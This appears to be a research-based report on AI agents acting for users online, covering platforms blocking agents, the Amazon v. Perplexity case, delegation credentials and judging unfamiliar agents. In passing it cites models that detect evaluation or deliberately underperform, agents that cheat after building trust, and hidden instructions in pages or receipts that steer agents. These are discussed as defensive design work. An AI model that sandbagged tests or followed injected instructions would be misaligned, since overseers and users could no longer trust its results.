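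Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that Ana's permission should normally be enough. She is entitled to use the hotel's site, and her agent exercises that entitlement rather than claiming a new one, just as a relative who makes medical decisions for an incapacitated patient exercises the patient's authority. Blocking the agent therefore amounts to blocking Ana, provided that it stays within what she authorised and what she could do herself. They conclude that there should be a strong presumption against blocking it.

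One objection is that services may already forbid customers to lend an account to a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, while an AI agent was never going to be a customer. They think an agent is more like a browser, and a site should not make access depend on which browser a visitor uses.

In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

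Much of the dispute is about what an agent should be compared to. The agent gains nothing from a purchase, but the company behind it may earn money, collect data and come between the shop and its customers, much as a delivery app does. Pattison and colleagues say that an agent exceeds its authority if it also gathers training data for its developer. A shop can't easily detect this, so their argument depends on agents being honest about whom they serve.

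For that reason, they want agents to identify themselves and show that a user authorised them, if necessary without naming the user, and they want services to disclose which agents they block and why. They also want every restriction to be proportionate, meaning that it helps against a concrete risk, no milder measure would work as well, and its costs don't outweigh its benefits. They accept that Wikipedia could ban TomWikiAssist, an agent that began writing and editing articles in March 2026, because large numbers of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review changes.

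Services object to open access on grounds of security, cost and lost business. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says whatever a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. Pattison and colleagues would let a service block an agent on good evidence of the kind of danger Amazon describes, including evidence from safety tests before anyone has been harmed, but not on speculation.

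Platforms have said that agents answering a single query may generate twenty times as much traffic as a person. A court acted on this kind of burden in 2000, when it stopped an auction aggregator from crawling eBay, where its crawler produced about 1.5% of daily traffic. But programs that collect training data account for far more AI traffic than users' agents do, by one estimate up to 32 times more at the 2025 peak. Instead of banning an agent that makes too many requests, a service can also slow it down or charge it.

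Lost business is the most contested reason for blocking agents. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without using their shopping history. Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes a shopping agent, said that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon disputes this, according to FindLaw. It is also developing its own shopping agents, so a ban on outside agents would shield them from competition as well as protect its customers.

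Pattison and colleagues point out that people may lawfully use ad blockers, and suggest that lost advertising revenue may not justify a ban on agents either. The comparison is imperfect, because a site can survive when some visitors block its advertisements but would need other income if most visitors sent agents. That is a reason to let sites charge agents, and Pattison and colleagues do allow restrictions based on cost. They admit that they have no complete plan for funding the web.

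They also concede that existing law helps them only in limited ways. American competition law imposes no general duty to help a rival, so they are asking for new rules.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading court case on this question concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose built-in agent can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch, and again afterwards, that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. In October 2025 a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of refusing to operate openly (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued the next month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

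A 2016 ruling supported Amazon's case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the user blocked by the platform*, 2026). In March 2026 a district judge called the case close but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. The appeals court suspended the ban and then, on 4 August, cancelled it.

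Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, meaning a person or a company. The judges considered the agent a tool, so they concluded that the user accesses Amazon with its help and that Perplexity probably does not access Amazon. In the 2016 case, the court had assumed that the third party gained access.

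The judges also worried that if Perplexity were breaking a criminal law, Amazon customers who asked its agent to buy something might be guilty of helping. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. Groups that represent neither company can therefore present arguments to the court in such a dispute, though they have no power to decide it.

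Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the panel either. Amazon claimed that the agent might choose a worse price or product, which the panel considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks in the statement from Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

Judge Smith wrote that the ruling creates no general law of agents and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, or could count as gaining access if it had more control over the agent. A court might rule differently on an agent that logs in from its developer's own servers. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

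Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin describes a shift from hacking law to contract law. Amazon now also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted.

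Amazon's block on Muse also relies on contract terms. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product, and on the evening of 20 September, customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store began seeing a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

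So a user's permission may protect an agent's developer from a hacking claim, but it does not oblige a shop to let the agent in. The case also shows why developers may not identify their agents. Perplexity chose not to send the short label that a browser can use to announce an AI agent, which would have let Amazon block it. If shops block agents that are identified, developers have little reason to identify them, and shops then have little choice but to treat the agents they can't recognise as intruders. Pattison and colleagues' two-way openness would solve this only if both sides had to accept it together.

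### People who never chose an agent

A tenant cannot leave a building as easily as Marek can ring another hotel. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) considers buildings in which agents from different suppliers act for owners, operators and occupants. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial, but it explains how people can come under the control of agents they never chose. Even if each agent stays within its own limits, the occupants have to live with the combined result.

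One reason is that the agents draw on a shared reserve. A warm building can go without heating for a while, and its electricity connection can carry only so much power. When an agent gets approval to delay the heating, it leaves less of that reserve for the next request. Ghoroghi warns that judging requests one at a time encourages agents to race for the reserve. A tenant without an agent would probably lose that race, since nobody would be making requests for her.

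Ghoroghi proposes a set of higher rules that would bind every agent, whoever built it. A separate program would check each command before it reached the equipment. Some settings would be easy to change; for example, a tenant's agent might relax the agreed temperature range by up to one degree. The limits on that power would be much harder to change.

Ghoroghi decides which rules to protect in this way by adapting a criterion that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed in 1962. For each kind of decision, they would choose the rule that minimizes the expected harm to people who did not agree to the decision plus the expected burden of reaching agreement. Ghoroghi compares worst cases instead, because nobody can give reliable odds for energy prices or the climate over the next 25 years. A rule should be hard to change if the worst harm from leaving it to the people present exceeds the worst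 harm from rigidity and delay.

A minimum winter temperature is a good candidate for a setting that should be hard to change. The owner and current tenants could agree to lower it in return for cheaper rent, and the next tenants would inherit a cold building without having had a say. The hours of a cheap night tariff can stay easy to change because they mostly affect people already in the building.

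The checking program would need oversight of its own. A faulty sensor could make it refuse a sensible command, and Ghoroghi wants people to be given reasons, a way to appeal and a remedy when that happens. The scheme also depends on having one checkpoint that every command passes through. A building's heating can be set up this way, but in the case of Ana's trip, the four hotels have no common point at which anyone could refuse the extra holds.

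### Ability to act and exposure to harm

One principle is to give oversight powers to whoever can use them. The party that can see a fault and stop it will act fastest, and a right to stop an agent is of little use without the means to do it. A competing principle is to give these powers to the people who could be harmed, because others are likely to give too little weight to their losses.

Ana's trip is a problem for the first principle. The search company can see the holds best and stop them fastest, but it also ordered them. Amazon was able to shut out Muse in an evening, but it has a competing product. Its security concerns may be sincere, but customers can't tell how much those concerns influenced the decision.

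Exposure to harm does not work well as the only basis for oversight either. Marek doesn't know that he was exposed. Almost every traveller is exposed to some degree, and if each had a veto, no agent could book anything. Companies can also exaggerate their exposure, so somebody has to test the evidence, as the judges did with Amazon's evidence.

The principles are easier to reconcile if they apply to different decisions. When a fault is spreading quickly, the operator of a booking platform must be free to cut agents off without consulting anyone. A limit on how many rooms one traveller may hold can be decided more slowly, and people who book by telephone have as much at stake in it as people with agents. Likewise, a building's operator has to run the heating, but the occupants should have a say in the minimum temperature, and someone should represent future occupants. A party that acts in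 an emergency should have to explain its decision afterwards to someone who can reverse it.

Giving Marek a say is harder because he will never file a complaint. The best evidence of his loss is in the hotels' records, which show how many rooms each search company released late and how many of those stayed empty. If hotels had to publish those figures, a consumer group or regulator could take up the problem without waiting for him to discover it.

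## Proving who an agent is and on whose authority it acts

A hotel can count late cancellations by company only if it knows which company each agent belongs to, and often it doesn't. The easiest way for someone to let an agent use a website is to give it their own password, and the hotel then sees an ordinary customer logging in. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the American standards agency, warns that sharing passwords makes it hard to hold anyone accountable afterwards. The alternative is to give the agent its own credential, a digitally signed statement about the agent or its principal that others can verify.

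### Four questions about one booking

When the search agent asks for a room, the hotel could want to know four different things:

- **Which software is this?** It is a particular version of the search company's booking program, and perhaps one of a thousand copies running that evening.
- **Who answers for it?** The search company does, as deployer.
- **For whom is it acting now?** It is acting for Ana, though an hour ago it may have acted for somebody else.
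- **What may it do?** It may book one hotel room for up to 540 euros before noon on Friday.

If the agent logs in with Ana's password, the hotel mistakes it for Ana, holds her responsible for whatever it does, and lets it do everything her account allows.

The hotel rarely needs all four answers. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which program made a request reveals little about whether to allow it. An agent can also show it has permission without naming the person who gave it. A hotel that has already taken a deposit may only need to see the permission and know which company to complain to.

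Standards bodies are still working out what an agent's identity should contain. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. Many services don't check identity at all. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) cite a survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. About 41% of them required no authentication.

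### Signatures and credentials

To sign messages digitally, a person or program needs two matching numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to everyone. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail.

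*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles. An issuer signs a credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it before granting access. The verifier is usually also the relying party, which decides whether to accept the agent based on the credential. A valid signature shows that someone with the issuer's private key signed exactly this statement, but the statement may be false and the key may have been stolen.

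Many systems use bearer tokens, which are credentials that anyone with a copy can use. NIST notes that people often leave these tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. A safer credential contains the holder's public key and requires the holder to sign each request with the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

### Ana's grant, step by step

Websites already let people delegate limited access through OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may read a calendar. One way to pass on a narrower permission under OAuth is to ask a central server for a new token each time. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes credentials that an agent can narrow by itself. Applied to Ana's trip, with her bank as the first issuer, the process would go like this:

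1. **Grant.** Ana approves the task, and the bank signs a credential for her personal agent. The agent may buy train tickets, museum tickets and one hotel room, spend up to 600 euros in total, and delegate parts of the task until 6 p.m. on Friday.
2. **Onward grant.** Her agent writes a narrower credential for the search agent, signs it with its own key and attaches it to the original. It does not have to contact the bank.
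3. **Presentation.** The search agent sends the hotel both credentials, together with a booking request signed with its own key.
4. **Check.** The hotel's software checks every signature, confirms that the second credential is no broader than the first, and compares the request with the limits. It can do this offline if it already has the bank's public key.
5. **Expiry.** At noon on Friday the search agent's credential stops working, without anyone having to cancel it.

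If Ana changes her mind on Wednesday, she needs to revoke a credential, which means withdrawing it before it expires. The hotel can't tell from the credentials alone whether one has been revoked. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the checker works backwards from the last credential to the first, testing each one's signature, limits and revocation status. It never relies on the result of an earlier check. This catches a revocation sooner, but the checker needs up-to-date information about every credential.

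### The rules for passing authority on

Suppose an agent holds a grant with permissions *P*, expiry time *T* and budget *B*, and has spent *S* itself. It makes *n* onward grants, and grant number *i* has permissions *Pᵢ*, expiry *Tᵢ* and budget *bᵢ*. The rules are:

- *Pᵢ* ⊆ *P* for every *i*: an onward grant contains only permissions that the grantor has.
- *Tᵢ* ≤ *T* for every *i*: it expires no later than the grantor's own grant.
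- *b₁* + … + *bₙ* ≤ *B* − *S*: all the onward budgets together fit within what the grantor has left.

Ana's agent buys a train ticket for 45 euros, leaving 555 of the 600. It gives the search agent 540 for the hotel and then tries to give a tour agent 30 for a museum ticket. Meanwhile, the search agent tries to have a partner's agent hire a car.

| Onward grant | Permissions | Expiry | Budget | Result |
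|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent to search agent: one hotel room | Included | Friday noon, before 6 p.m. | 540 ≤ 555 | Allowed |
| Ana's agent to tour agent: one museum ticket | Included | Friday noon, before 6 p.m. | 540 + 30 > 555 | Refused |
| Search agent to partner's agent: one hire car | Not included | Saturday, after Friday noon | 50 ≤ 540 | Refused |

Wei and Xiong prove that a chain built this way can never widen permissions, however long it gets, because each grant is a subset of the one before and the last is therefore a subset of the first. Even if a hostile web page causes the search agent to try to hire a car, the attempt fails as long as something checks every action against the grant.

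The budget rule is harder to enforce because the credentials don't show how much of the budget the grantor has given to other agents. The tour agent's credential would have a limit of 30 euros, well under Ana's 600, and a museum that saw only this credential would find nothing wrong. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, puts a budget ceiling in the first credential of a chain. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, note that this limits each credential but leaves other software to track the running total.

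Someone therefore has to keep a ledger, and in Ana's case it could be the bank. The ledger must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, or two agents could both see the last 15 euros and both spend it. It also needs an overall limit across all of a person's tasks. Wei and Xiong point out that without one, an agent could split one job into several tasks and collect a full budget for each.

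Lost messages cause another problem. Suppose the search agent pays for the room but the hotel's confirmation never arrives. Ana's agent waits, assumes that the payment failed, and releases the 540 euros for a room elsewhere. Then the first payment goes through. Ana has now spent 1,125 euros, although every agent followed the rules as far as it could tell. Zhu and Wang would keep the money reserved until there is reliable evidence that the payment happened or didn't. If no evidence ever comes, the ledger writes the sum off, and no agent can spend it again. At every moment, the following sum must hold:

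available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

This prevents overspending but sometimes freezes money that Ana could have used. Zhu and Wang checked the method with formal proofs and with software tests that included deliberate crashes, but not in a working market.

The same accounting could have limited the search company's hoarding. A free hold turns into a charge if nobody releases it in time. If Ana's ledger had reserved the full price of each hold, it would have rejected the second one. This would have helped Marek only by accident, and only if the search company made its holds against Ana's budget instead of its own account.

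### Names, credentials and graphs

The designs now on offer answer different parts of the hotel's four questions, and they depend on different parties.

| | Agent Name Service | Decentralised identifiers with credentials | Authorisation graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues | A registration authority | The agent's controller creates the identifier; others sign credentials about it | Users delegate; a central service records it |
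| Who checks | The counterparty | The relying party | The central service, at each request |
| Who can revoke | The registration authority, at the deployer's request or after a change of control | The issuer of the credential | Whoever may remove a link from the graph |
| If the issuer is offline | No new registrations; existing certificates work until they expire | No new credentials; existing signatures still verify | No decisions, so agents have to stop |
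| If an attacker controls the issuer | False registrations, which auditors may trace in the log | False credentials that look genuine | False permissions that look genuine |

Agent Name Service ties each agent to an Internet domain name. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the service, and *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft design. The deployer first proves control of the domain by publishing a code that the registration authority chooses. The authority then issues a certificate for a name that combines the domain and the software's version number, and records the registration in a public log.

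To make old entries hard to alter unnoticed, software computes a short fingerprint of each log entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint stands for the whole log. Any change to an entry would change that final fingerprint. Proving that a log of a billion entries contains a particular one takes about 30 fingerprints. This protection weakens if one company runs both the registration authority and the log, because it could then forge an entry from the start. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing the final fingerprint on a ledger that neither the authority nor the log's operator controls.

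Outside monitors can look for agents whose published details no longer match the log, but they can't revoke anything. Before the authority acts, it must receive reports from more than one monitor and verify the problem. It first hides the agent from search services, a step it can undo.

Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with a payment agent that must send $50,000 to a supplier and meets an impostor at a similar-looking domain. Proof of domain control alone does not expose the impostor, who controls the similar domain and could register it too. The payer has to know the supplier's real domain or check an official company identifier, which is optional in the draft. The certificate also records the version the deployer declared, which may not be the version the deployer is running.

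Decentralised identifiers need no registrar. Ramil and colleagues explain that the holder derives such an identifier from a public key and proves control of it by signing with the private key. The signature alone shows only that the same key holder has returned. Credentials add facts about the holder, such as a search company's statement that an agent belongs to it. KYA-OS, a framework described in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), also uses signed credentials for delegation. It has three levels of conformance and introduces revocation only at the second, so a relying party that accepts the first may have no way to learn of a revocation.

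Anyone can create thousands of these identifiers at almost no cost, so they don't prevent a Sybil attack. Trust depends instead on the issuers of credentials. An attacker who takes over an accepted issuer can vouch for an agent with a secretly replaced model. Ramil and colleagues propose catching such a swap by comparing the agent's current behaviour with a recorded profile. *InterSAGE* (2026) limits the damage by having the developer sign the widest set of powers an agent can ever have, and the operator sign a smaller set within it. An attacker who takes over the operator's systems still can't exceed the developer's limits.

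An authorisation graph is a continually updated map of which people may use which resources and which agents act for them. It stays in one place, unlike credentials, which travel with the agent. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a programmer who may read a project's design document. She delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a reading agent. When the reading agent requests the document, the system checks that there is an unbroken path from Alice to the agent and that the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. The agent loses access if either the path or the session disappears. Suppose the document contains a hidden instruction to publish the project's code. The reading agent may try to follow it, but publishing requires a separate delegation, which the agent doesn't have.

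### What Ibrahim and Li proved and measured

Ibrahim and Li designed their graph to be added to permission systems that companies already use. They prove that adding it doesn't change any human user's permissions. They also prove that an agent can use a resource only if some human has permission to use it, a valid chain of delegations runs from that human to the agent, and the agent has a suitable session. The agent therefore loses access once revocation leaves no human for whom all three conditions hold.

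These proofs guarantee less than the narrowing rules do. They compare an agent's access with a human's permissions, but not with the access that the agent above it in the chain received. Ibrahim and Li leave the policy's designer to define when one scope is narrower than another. The graph also does not keep a running total of money.

To measure the overhead, they built synthetic versions of Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, and ran 1,000 operations in each of 13 scenarios on an ordinary laptop processor. The median permission check took less than 7 milliseconds in every scenario. Adding agents raised the median by at most 32%. In the largest scenarios, though, it more than doubled the mean, because a minority of checks became much slower. Recording a new delegation typically took between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds. Memory use rose by at most 20%.

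Delays this short would be unnoticeable next to the seconds a language model may take to plan a step. Real companies have messier permissions than the generated data, so the slow minority deserves more attention than the median. A larger obstacle for open environments is that Ibrahim and Li assume one central system that all agents can reach and trust. A company can provide that for its own staff, but Ana's bank, the search company and a hotel abroad would first have to agree on who runs it.

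The designs can work together. The hotel could identify the search company through its domain, check Ana's permission through a signed chain, and never see the graph that the search company uses internally. Courtney and colleagues expect a similar division. In their draft, the agent proves its own identity, and the human's authorisation travels separately.

### A valid credential and a bad booking

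The search company that held four rooms could have passed every identity check described here, and so could a fraudster who registers an agent under his own domain. The Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* states that applications still have to decide what an agent may do. A verified identity helps after something has gone wrong, because the hotel then knows whom to bill or ban. It also allows an agent's conduct to be recorded over time, though a new agent has no record even if its certificate is valid.

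Limits on authority have a similar weakness. Ana's grant allows the search agent to book one room for up to 540 euros. The agent could follow every rule in the grant and still book a non-refundable room beside a motorway, because the rules cover the purchase but not whether the room suits the pleasant weekend she wanted.

Permissions are often vague. Wei and Xiong observe that permission to send email does not specify which email. They propose that permissions list specific effects instead, such as "send this expense summary to Alice". If a malicious receipt then tricked the agent into copying in Bob, the mail system would refuse. But if the user has approved both Alice and Bob as recipients, the receipt can still steer the agent towards Bob.

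This approach relies on each service to provide a true and current list of everything a request can cause, including what it passes on to others. A wrong list would break the guarantee without anyone noticing. Wei and Xiong regard this reliance as the hardest assumption in their model, and they have not yet measured the scheme in use.

Credentials could carry more of what the user meant. *SentinelAgent* (2026) puts the user's stated intent in each delegation token, along with the permissions, so a checker can compare a strange booking with that intent. But deciding whether a room by a motorway fits "a quiet weekend" takes judgement, unlike deciding whether 540 is less than 555, and a checker that uses a language model can make mistakes.

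Asking Ana to approve each step would catch some bad bookings, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Wei and Xiong would reserve fresh approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and disclosures. For Ana, that would mean one request, just before the hotel charges her card.

### What the hotel learns about Ana

All this proof creates records, and Flanagan worries that services could use agents' identifiers to link a person's activities across unrelated parts of life. Website tracking already does this, but an agent's messages can reveal more. A list of visited airline sites shows that someone may be travelling. An agent's instructions might show that she needs a flight that suits a medical condition and is going to a job interview her employer doesn't know about.

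Some of the designs above would increase this exposure. The first credential in an *AIP* chain names the person or system that started the chain and gives the budget ceiling. Each later credential must describe the purpose of the delegation. If the hotel receives Ana's whole chain, it learns that she was willing to pay up to 540 euros before quoting her a price.

One reply is selective disclosure, in which the holder reveals only some of the statements in a credential and proves that the issuer signed them. With a suitable form of proof, Ana's agent could show that its authority covers a 480-euro room without revealing the limit. This works well for facts the hotel doesn't need, but it can't hide facts the hotel requires, such as a guest's name at check-in. Services can also still link the agent's visits if it uses the same key or payment card everywhere, however little each credential reveals.

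Another reply is to identify only the company that deploys the agent. The hotel knows the search company, which can reach Ana if there is a dispute. This gives customers good protection when thousands of them share one deployer, but almost no protection to someone who runs OpenClaw on her own laptop, because she is the deployer.

She could use a pseudonym instead. A trusted issuer would check who she is, give her agent a different identifier for each service, and keep the link to her name sealed unless a court or an agreed dispute process required its disclosure. The hotel could then pursue a serious claim without knowing her identity from the start. But the issuer would hold a list connecting all her pseudonyms, which would attract thieves and governments. The parties would also have to agree on who may open the list, and a hotel in another country might have no practical way to request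 her name.

It is also hard to decide how long a pseudonym should last. If Ana's agent uses a new one for every booking, a hotel can't link her trips, but it also can't learn that she always turns up. Someone who never turns up can likewise book again with no record of missed bookings, unless the issuer limits how many pseudonyms each person may have.

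## Judging how an unfamiliar agent will behave

Suppose Ana's personal agent finds a search agent it has never used. The search agent offers a hotel room for 500 euros, 20 euros less than any other offer, if Ana pays in advance. Its credentials are valid and show which company runs it, but not whether that company will book the room or just keep the money.

### When the risk is worth taking

Let *p* be the chance that the agent behaves well, *G* what Ana gains if it does, and *L* what she loses if it doesn't. On average she comes out ahead if:

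*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If *p* is 0.98, the left side is 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 and the right side is 0.02 × 500 = 10, so Ana should accept. If a company uses the same agent to book 5,000 euros' worth of conference rooms, also to save 20 euros, the right side rises to 100 and the company should refuse. To justify accepting, *p* has to exceed *L* / (*L* + *G*), which is 0.962 for Ana and 0.996 for the company.

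*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes an agent's reputation from trust in it. Reputation is the agent's public, verifiable history, which is the same for everyone. Trust depends on a private threshold that each party relying on the agent sets for the task. Ana and the company can read the same record, reach opposite decisions and both be right. A registry that simply marked agents as "trusted" would therefore mislead some of its users.

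The rule is too lenient for anyone who can't afford the loss, since it treats losing 500 euros as 25 times as bad as missing a saving of 20. It also needs a value for *p*, which nobody knows. An agent that behaves well in 99.6% of deals has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 750 without a failure. To be 95% confident that the agent meets its threshold, the company would need to see about that many deals without a failure, and those deals would have to resemble the one on offer.

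### Five kinds of evidence

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares the methods agent protocols use to establish trust and concludes that none is enough alone. Five of the methods provide evidence about an agent's conduct.

| Evidence | What it shows | Who pays | How someone can fake it | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claims | What the deployer says it can do | The deployer, very little | By writing something false | When the deployer stops updating them |
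| Test certificate | It passed certain tests on a certain day | Usually the deployer | By corrupting or fooling the tester | When the model or its instructions change |
| Ratings | What past counterparties say about it | The raters, in time | By inventing counterparties | When the model or the owner changes |
| Deposit | Its deployer will lose money if found at fault | The deployer, in tied-up cash | By colluding with whoever decides disputes | When a deal outgrows the deposit |
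| Technical proof | A given program ran | Usually the deployer, in computing and hardware | By breaking the hardware, or proving only the flattering steps | When the program changes |

Judging an unfamiliar agent usually starts with what it claims about itself. In Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents, each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and contact details. Such cards are useful for finding candidates, since no outside body could keep certifying facts that change by the hour, such as whether an agent has spare capacity. But nobody checks the card, and even an honest deployer's agent may overstate its abilities in conversation. Reid and colleagues note that language models are prone to fabricate answers and often misstate how confident they are.

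A certificate replaces the deployer's word with a tester's, but a deployer who chooses and pays the tester has a reason to pick a lenient one. A certificate can also mislead when people apply it to other work, such as taking a pass in hotel booking as evidence that an agent can handle medical records. A problem specific to AI is that a model may detect that it is being evaluated or deliberately underperform, as leading models did in experiments cited by Tomašev and colleagues. A pass may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent behaves outside the test.

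Ratings can cover things that are hard to test, such as how an agent treated a customer whose train was late. But writing a rating takes effort, mostly benefits strangers, and can be risky. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes eBay users who held back bad ratings because they feared getting one in return. After a mix-up, one seller sent a buyer a cheque for more than the item had cost and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

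Tomašev and colleagues consider three ways to build a reputation. A permanent ledger of completed jobs is hard to alter, but an agent can improve its score by accepting only easy jobs. Signed statements about particular skills, such as translating legal documents, are more informative than a single score. The third way is to rate how an agent works, including how clearly it explains itself and whether it follows safety rules. However, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, a model's written reasoning does not always match what it computed. Any of these systems can also treat an agent unfairly, since a rival may report failures that never happened, or the agent may be blamed for carrying out a user's malicious order.

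A deposit puts the deployer's money at risk. In the version Tomašev and colleagues describe, the search company places a sum in escrow before it starts. The work counts as satisfactory unless the customer objects within a set period and puts up an equal sum. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who forfeits the money. The matching sum discourages false complaints, but Ana may not have another 500 euros to spare. Hu and Rong add that large deposits favour wealthy companies, and that no deposit deters someone willing to lose it to do damage.

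Technical proof can come from a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor. The processor computes and signs a fingerprint of the program loaded there, and Ana's agent can compare it with the fingerprint of a program that a tester has examined. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data, though producing one can take a lot of time and computing power. Somebody can also run the job again and compare the results.

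Hu and Rong point out that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". If the search company wrote a program to pocket advance payments, a perfect proof would only show that this exact program had run. The fingerprint also covers only what is inside the sealed area, so it misses most of the decisions if the program sends its questions to a language model on somebody else's servers.

A model update can undermine several kinds of evidence at once. In an online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agent registries, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature does not cover its language model, so the agent could behave quite differently under the same identity. Its certificate and ratings would then both describe the agent as it was before the update, and having both would offer no more protection than having one. A fingerprint that covered the model would at least stop matching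 after an update. Hu and Rong recommend closer scrutiny for a period after any major update, and a fresh assessment after a change of owner or a security incident. These measures depend on someone announcing the change, which a deployer with thousands of good ratings has little reason to do.

### Why a good record can precede a large theft

Even with the same model and the same owner, a spotless record on small deals says little about a large one. Suppose the search company earns 2 euros from each honest deal, and each later deal is worth 0.99 of the one before, perhaps because there is a 1% chance each time that the business closes. Its future honest earnings are worth:

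2 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.99² + 2 × 0.99³ + … = 2 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 198 euros

Stealing 50 euros would be foolish because the company would lose 198 euros of future business, but stealing Ana's 500 would be profitable. The record may be accurate, though it was built up when theft was unprofitable. Behaving well to gain trust and then cheating when the stakes are highest is a strategy Hu and Rong call "reputation milking".

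A company may do this without having planned it from the start. If its trade declines and each deal is worth 0.95 of the one before, its future deals are worth 38 euros instead of 198. It then has far less to lose by cheating, but its score has not changed. For the same reason, *p* in the acceptance rule can't be taken directly from a record. When more is at risk, *L* rises, but *p* may fall because the temptation to cheat is greater.

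A deposit can make theft unprofitable when the threat of losing future business isn't enough. Assuming that the company would lose all its future business after stealing 500 euros, it would also have to forfeit a deposit of more than 302 euros to come out behind. If the panel found against it only half the time, the deposit would have to exceed 604 euros. This calculation leaves out conscience and the courts, which keep many companies honest even when theft would be profitable. The result is most worrying where the victim can't find the company or sue it.

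### Cheap new identities

The thief loses 198 euros of future business only if it can't start again under another name. If a new name is free and customers treat newcomers as well as they treat established companies, it loses nothing, so even a small theft is profitable.

Friedman and Resnick studied this problem long before there were AI agents to rate. In their model, a large population of players is paired at random each round, and each player cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive.

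If players in a repeated game must keep their names, almost all of them can cooperate, because the others will punish a cheater in the next round. But a cheater who can change names freely can return as a newcomer. In theory, the players could deter cheating by agreeing that everyone will stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats. In a large population, though, somebody will soon cheat by mistake and end cooperation for everyone.

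A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway to become established. A player who cheats and changes names has to go through this again, which removes the profit from cheating. Honest newcomers also have to accept this treatment, because other players can change names. When a share *α* of the players is replaced in each round, the average player loses *α* / (2 − *α*) of the value of full cooperation. If a tenth of the players are replaced, the loss is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better.

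In practice, newcomers' dues are milder than being cheated. Sellers on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader with no reputation sent their card first. A new search agent could similarly offer to let Ana pay after she has checked in.

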